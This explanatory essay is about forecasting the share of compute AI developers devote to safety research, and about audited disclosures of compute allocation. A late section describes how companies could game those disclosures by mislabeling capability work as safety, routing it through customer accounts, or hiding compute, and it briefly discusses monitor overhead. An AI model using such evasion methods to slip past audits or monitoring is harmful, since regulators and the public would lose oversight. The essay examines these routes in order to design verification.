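Gan's model describes how a company should divide its compute to reduce danger. To predict how a company will actually divide it, a forecaster has to choose a quantity that people can check later, forecast supply and demand, estimate how the company will respond, allow for shocks such as accidents and new laws, and then score the result.

### Choosing something to predict

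Forecasting these choices works better with specific questions, such as "What share of its research compute will Anthropic report using for safety research in July 2027?" This question specifies a company, a date and a denominator, and forecasters can start from Anthropic's figure of about 6% for one week in July 2026. A vaguer question, such as "Will Anthropic neglect safety next year?", has no agreed answer.

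The question also needs a rule for the case where Anthropic publishes nothing. Forecasters usually cancel a question in that case, but a company may well stop publishing because its share has fallen, and canceling would then remove the worst outcomes from the record. It is safer to forecast separately whether the company will publish. The question should also copy the company's definition of safety research word for word, because compute accounting has no generally accepted standard, as CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, points out.

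Developers have also begun to publish a measure of capability. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the history of the company's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. He proposed that developers adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded with Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but he sees several drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

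Loss is a single number with a published history, so it would make a good forecasting question, but it is weak evidence of how a company divides its compute. A company can lower its loss with more chips or better algorithms, and loss doesn't measure what a model later learns from reinforcement learning.

### Forecasting supply and demand

Supply is the easier half to forecast, because data centers take years to build and companies announce them early. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI expected its data center capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power would grow faster because chips keep improving. Some outside analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which implies their computing power would roughly quadruple in a year.

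Forecasts based on plans like these should allow for delays. If a company plans to quadruple its compute but a quarter of the new chips arrive late, its compute grows 3.25-fold instead.

Demand has surprised people more. In a survey about AI in 2025, forecasters underestimated the leading developers' combined revenue by about a factor of two, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that most groups had also underestimated how fast AI's abilities would improve. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, did worst. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

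Better models attract more use, so people who underestimate progress will probably also expect the shortage to end sooner than it does. But forecasting the shortage doesn't require a precise figure for demand. If demand for tokens and capacity started out equal, and demand grew fivefold a year (half of Epoch AI's estimate) while capacity grew 3.4-fold, demand would still exceed capacity by almost half after one year.

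### What to watch

Chip rents are the quickest sign of a shortage, but forecasters need to decide in advance which price to use. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual rentals from smaller, specialized cloud companies put an H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised rate in a sample of 36 listings was $3.53. That 29% gap is about as large as the whole rise in rents in early 2026, so a forecaster who switched measures partway through could see a shortage appear or vanish when the market hadn't changed.

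Silicon Data sells several daily indexes, including the *LLM Token Expenditure Index (SDLLMTK)*. Most of them track rents for particular chips. The company also sells a forward curve, which estimates future rents. It has an interest in promoting its data, but if the curve shows rents rising, a forecaster who expects the shortage to end should at least be able to explain why.

The rents, usage limits and availability in the table are evidence of scarcity. The safety share and monitoring coverage are evidence of what a developer does for resilience.

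| Indicator | Change to look for | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for one type of chip | The rent holds steady or rises as the chip ages | Large developers get much of their compute under long contracts at other prices |
| Usage limits | A company tightens limits or turns away new subscribers | It may be steering customers toward a more expensive plan |
| Availability | Overload errors become more common | Most outages with a known cause have nothing to do with a lack of chips |
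| Disclosed safety share | The share falls over several months | One large training run can change a weekly figure |
| Monitoring coverage | A company monitors less of its models' work | It may have stopped checking work that carries little risk |

### How strongly does a company respond?

Suppose a company's research compute grows by a factor *G* and its safety compute grows by *G*^*e*. Safety's share of research compute then changes by a factor of *G*^(*e* − 1). The share stays constant if *e* is 1, while an *e* of 0 means that the amount of safety compute is fixed, as in some readings of OpenAI's 2023 pledge.

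If a safety team's share of compute starts at 6% and research compute quadruples, the share falls to 1.5% when *e* is 0 and to 4.5% when *e* is 0.8, stays at 6% when *e* is 1, and rises to 7.9% when *e* is 1.2. When compute is growing this fast, modest differences in how a company treats its safety team therefore soon lead to substantial differences in the team's share.

Two disclosures would be enough for a first estimate of *e*. If a company's share fell from 6% to 5% while its research compute doubled, *e* would be about 0.74. That number wouldn't isolate the effect of scarcity. The company might have changed its leaders or had trouble hiring safety researchers, and it could be just as short of compute after the doubling as before.

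Comparing two companies would help. Suppose both report 6%, and then one opens a large data center and goes to 8% while the other gets no new chips and goes to 7%. Something that affected both companies, such as an accident or a new law, may explain the one-point rise they share. The extra point at the company with the new data center is a better estimate of the effect of more compute than its full two-point rise. A few comparisons like this would be better evidence of whether scarcity reduces safety work than years of data from one company.

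### Evidence from airlines, factories and offices

There have been too few AI compute shortages to calculate a base rate, but researchers have studied what other industries do with safety and maintenance when resources are tight.

Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990) examined 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Less profitable airlines had higher rates of accidents and incidents, particularly if they were small. This correlation doesn't establish that low profits cause accidents, because bad management might cause both.

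Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) come closer to showing causation in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. They found that workers suffered more injuries at firms with more debt, and that injury rates rose after sudden drops in cash flow and fell after sudden increases. Because changes in both directions had the expected effect, bad management alone is a less likely explanation. Firms with more injuries also lost substantial market value, so cutting safety wasn't obviously a good way to save money.

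Nelson Repenning and John Sterman (2001) explain how sensible managers can end up neglecting maintenance in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*. Suppose a team spends 40 hours a week on production and 10 on maintenance. If it moves all 10 hours to production, output rises by a quarter at once. Months later the neglected machines start breaking down, which costs the team 15 hours a week, so it now gets only 35 good hours. Its managers see output falling and push for still more production. Getting out of this trap requires accepting lower output for a while, which is hardest when the pressure is greatest. (The numbers are invented. Repenning and Sterman worked from case studies, which show how the trap operates but not how often firms fall into it.)

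All this makes it plausible that a compute shortage reduces safety work, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. Airlines and factories that were short of money could have bought more safety with more money. The leading AI developers have mostly had money and lacked chips, so they can still hire safety staff during a shortage. Their total compute is also growing several-fold a year, so a safety team can get more chips every month even as its share falls, whereas an airline that is losing money often has to cut its spending in absolute terms.

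Managers in the older industries also eventually see some of the results of neglect, because regulators investigate plane crashes and firms record injuries. The results of skipping research on future AI models are much harder to see, so scarcity could affect AI developers more than it affected airlines, though political attention to AI could reduce the effect.

Cohn and Wardlaw's evidence would apply more directly if Anthropic's revenue dropped and its compute contracts left it short of cash.

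### An example with invented probabilities

Return to the question about Anthropic's safety share in July 2027. All the probabilities and shares here are invented to show the method.

There is a 50% chance that the shortage persists quietly, in which case the share is 5% of research compute. There is a 30% chance that an incident or a new rule intervenes and the share rises to 10%. And there is a 20% chance that supply eases and the share is 7%. The expected share is

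0.5 × 5% + 0.3 × 10% + 0.2 × 7% = 6.9%

The 6.9% figure is an average, and the most likely result is 5%. Reporting only the average leaves out most of the information in the forecast.

The outcomes need precise definitions. "Supply eases" could mean that the transaction index for an H100 falls below $2 an hour. "An incident or rule intervenes" could mean that Anthropic publicly attributes an increase in safety research to an accident or a law. If both happen, the second could take priority. Everything else would count as a quiet shortage.

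The next table changes one assumption at a time. When one probability changes, the other two keep their ratio to each other.

| Assumption | Range tried | Expected safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Share after an incident or rule | 5% to 15% | 5.4% to 8.4% |
| Chance of an incident or rule | 10% to 50% | 6.0% to 7.8% |
| Share if the shortage persists quietly | 4% to 6% | 6.4% to 7.4% |
| Share if supply eases | 5% to 9% | 6.5% to 7.3% |
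| Chance that supply eases | 5% to 35% | 6.9% throughout |

The share after an incident matters most, partly because it has the widest range. The range should be wide because a serious incident could leave the safety share unchanged. OpenAI reacted to its accidents in 2026 largely by expanding monitoring, which counts as a safeguard and not as safety research. More incidents are likely, but the 30% is the chance of one that moves research compute to safety, which is much less likely.

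The chance that supply eases hardly affects the expected share, because the 7% predicted for that outcome is close to the average of the predictions for the other two. Someone who thinks scarcity is the main reason for low safety spending would use different numbers, perhaps 3% in a quiet shortage and 10% if supply eases. The expected share would still be close to the original, at 6.5%, but moving 10 points of probability from a quiet shortage to easier supply would raise it by 0.7 points instead of 0.2. Two forecasters can therefore expect a similar share while disagreeing about whether scarcity is the main cause of low safety spending, and only their separate predictions for each outcome reveal the disagreement.

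### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters can score the probabilities with the Brier score. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, which is the worst possible.

The example forecast scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38 if the shortage persists quietly, 0.78 if an incident or rule intervenes, and 0.98 if supply eases. A forecast that gave each outcome a one-in-three chance would score 0.67 whatever happened, so the example does better only if the shortage persists quietly.

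The expected share needs a separate test, and the natural baseline is a forecast of no change from 6%. If the true share is 10%, the squared error is 9.6 for the example's forecast and 16 for no change. If the true share is 5%, the errors are 3.6 and 1, so the no-change forecast is more accurate.

The result of one forecast is weak evidence for or against a forecasting method. Forecasting five developers every quarter for two years would produce 40 results, but they would be far from independent, because the same memory shortage or law could affect all five companies.

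### How did past forecasts do?

The most detailed past forecast of how a leading developer would use its compute is *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI surpasses people by the end of 2027. In April 2025, Dean predicted the world's supply of compute, the leading company's share and how that company would divide its share among different uses. Dean used OpenAI as the leading company. The table compares some of the predictions with later estimates, mostly from Epoch AI.

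| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World's AI compute, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 16 million in operation, 20 million sold |
| Leading company's average compute in 2025 | 1.0 million | about 0.9 million |
| Its share of the world's compute, late 2025 | 9% | 10–15% |
| Its spending on compute in 2025 | $12.5 billion or $16 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Part of its compute that served customers in 2025 | 30% | about 50% |
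| Alignment research as a share of research compute, 2026 | about 1.3% | about 6% (Anthropic, one week) |

The 0.9 million figure assumes steady exponential growth between Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. There are two spending forecasts because the supplement gives different figures in two places, which is a good reason to settle on one before the results come in.

The forecasts of total compute were excellent, but partly by luck, because two errors largely canceled out. Dean expected the world's stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, but Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025. Dean also started from a higher estimate for the end of 2024. These errors won't keep canceling out. If the stock of chips sold tripled again in 2026, it would reach 60 million H100-equivalents, 50% more than the 40 million Dean predicted.

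Supply therefore grew faster than Dean expected, but there was still a shortage. Even a forecaster who had known the exact number of chips in advance could have failed to predict the shortage.

Dean correctly predicted that packaging and memory would limit chip production in 2025, but thought a shortage of logic wafers was very unlikely in the next three years. Logic chips were in short supply about a year later.

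The forecasts of how the company would divide its compute were less accurate. OpenAI used about half its compute to serve customers in 2025, rather than the forecast 30%. Based on its average compute that year, the difference was about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Dean had described this part of the supplement as a best guess rather than an informed forecast.

Dean predicted that alignment would get 3% of internal workloads in 2026. Internal workloads, which exclude training runs, would make up 30% of all compute, so alignment would get 0.9% of the total. Training runs would use another 40%, which makes alignment about 1.3% of research compute (internal workloads plus training runs). Anthropic's 6% is more than four times as high, but this doesn't show that developers in general devote four times as much compute to alignment as predicted. Anthropic has an unusually strong safety record, and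 some alignment work may take place within the training runs that Dean left out.

Nobody can yet score Dean's prediction that monitoring would use 2% of all compute in 2026. Dean assumed that a monitor would read half of what the model processed and use about a tenth as much compute per token, an overhead of 5%. OpenAI later reported an overhead of roughly 20% on the inference it monitored. If that inference used a tenth of the company's compute, monitoring would have used 2% of the total, as Dean predicted, but OpenAI hasn't published what fraction it used.

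Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the whole scenario in February 2026. They estimated that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Dean had expected a run four times as large as its predecessor to start in mid-2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo's best guess was that nobody had done one substantially larger than GPT-4.5's. They were grading their own group's work, but Epoch AI's figures support their assessment of total compute. Companies therefore had roughly as much compute as predicted, but probably used it differently than the scenario expected.

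An older forecast has a similar record. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) found that the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* mostly held up, including the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024, but that its political, geopolitical and cultural predictions mostly didn't. This makes the worked example less reliable, because its most important assumptions concern how a company reacts to an accident or a law. A forecaster should give those assumptions wide ranges and put more trust in the numbers for chips.

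### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Forecasts of the share of compute that developers devote to safety would improve quickly if developers published that share regularly and someone checked the figures. Lifland calls such reports "verified compute allocation disclosures" and proposes them as a first step toward pacing AI. Dean and Larsen describe how the disclosures would work.

A company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips, along with the chip type, the time and the number of chip-hours. For research, the log also records who owns the job, the code and data it uses, and any other jobs or AI agents it starts. For customer requests, it records the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. For monitoring jobs, it must also identify the work being monitored. The log needs these links between jobs because an AI agent working on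 safety could start an experiment that improves capability.

The company then converts its different chips to a common unit and uses both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into categories. It estimates idle compute separately, including spare machines, breakdowns and new equipment that isn't yet in use.

Next it publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error and descriptions of a random sample of projects. Dean and Larsen suggest putting the report in the safety framework that California's law SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where a false statement could have more serious legal consequences. Finally, an outside auditor checks the report.

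According to Lifland, an auditor has to verify that the compute it can see matches the company's figures, and that the company isn't using any hidden compute. Cloud companies could help detect it, since they know how many chips they rent to each developer.

Outside estimates are a much less precise check. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents of compute at the end of 2025 based on its electric power, and 1.64 million based on its cloud spending. For the end of 2024, the two methods differed by about 30%. Estimates like these could reveal that a company had reported only half its chips, but they would miss it if the company hid only a tenth of them.

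### Ways to game the categories

A company could hide capability research by labeling it as safety work, running experiments through what looks like a customer's account, or reporting working machines as idle. It could also have another company's model do research and bring the results back in. Customers' conversations can become training data, so Dean and Larsen mark the part of the compute used to serve customers that feeds into training, which is 2% of all compute in their example.

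If managers reward teams for keeping the capability share low, researchers will describe more of their projects as safety work. Dean and Larsen say they aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal. Westover and Sheffield suggest counting narrow safety work toward the capability total if auditors can't agree on which projects count as safety. That would make a cap on capability research harder to evade, but the disclosure would no longer contain a safety share to forecast.

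Dean and Larsen claim an error of about 6% with strict audits. If that means 6 percentage points, the error is small relative to a capability share of 64% but larger than a safety share of 5%. A company that reported 5% might be doing no safety research if the whole error were in its safety figure.

Checking the safety category separately would be far more precise. If an auditor drew the random sample of 30 projects from that category alone and found all of them genuine, a reported share of 5% would mean the true share was very probably at least 4.5%.

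Hidden compute is less of a problem when measuring safety's share of research compute. If a company reports 100 units of research compute, including 5 for safety, and hides another 6 that it uses for capability research, its true safety share is 4.7%, not the reported 5%. The same 6 units would matter much more under a 15% cap on capability research. Audits could therefore be good enough to score forecasts of safety research before they are good enough to enforce a slowdown.

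Verifying an agreement between rival countries is harder still, because neither would give the other's inspectors free access to its code and data. David (in Somerville) (2026), a blogger who isn't an expert in the field, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down data centers and using inspectors and satellites to check compliance. An American company that wants to publish its safety share can start with its own logs and an auditor it trusts.
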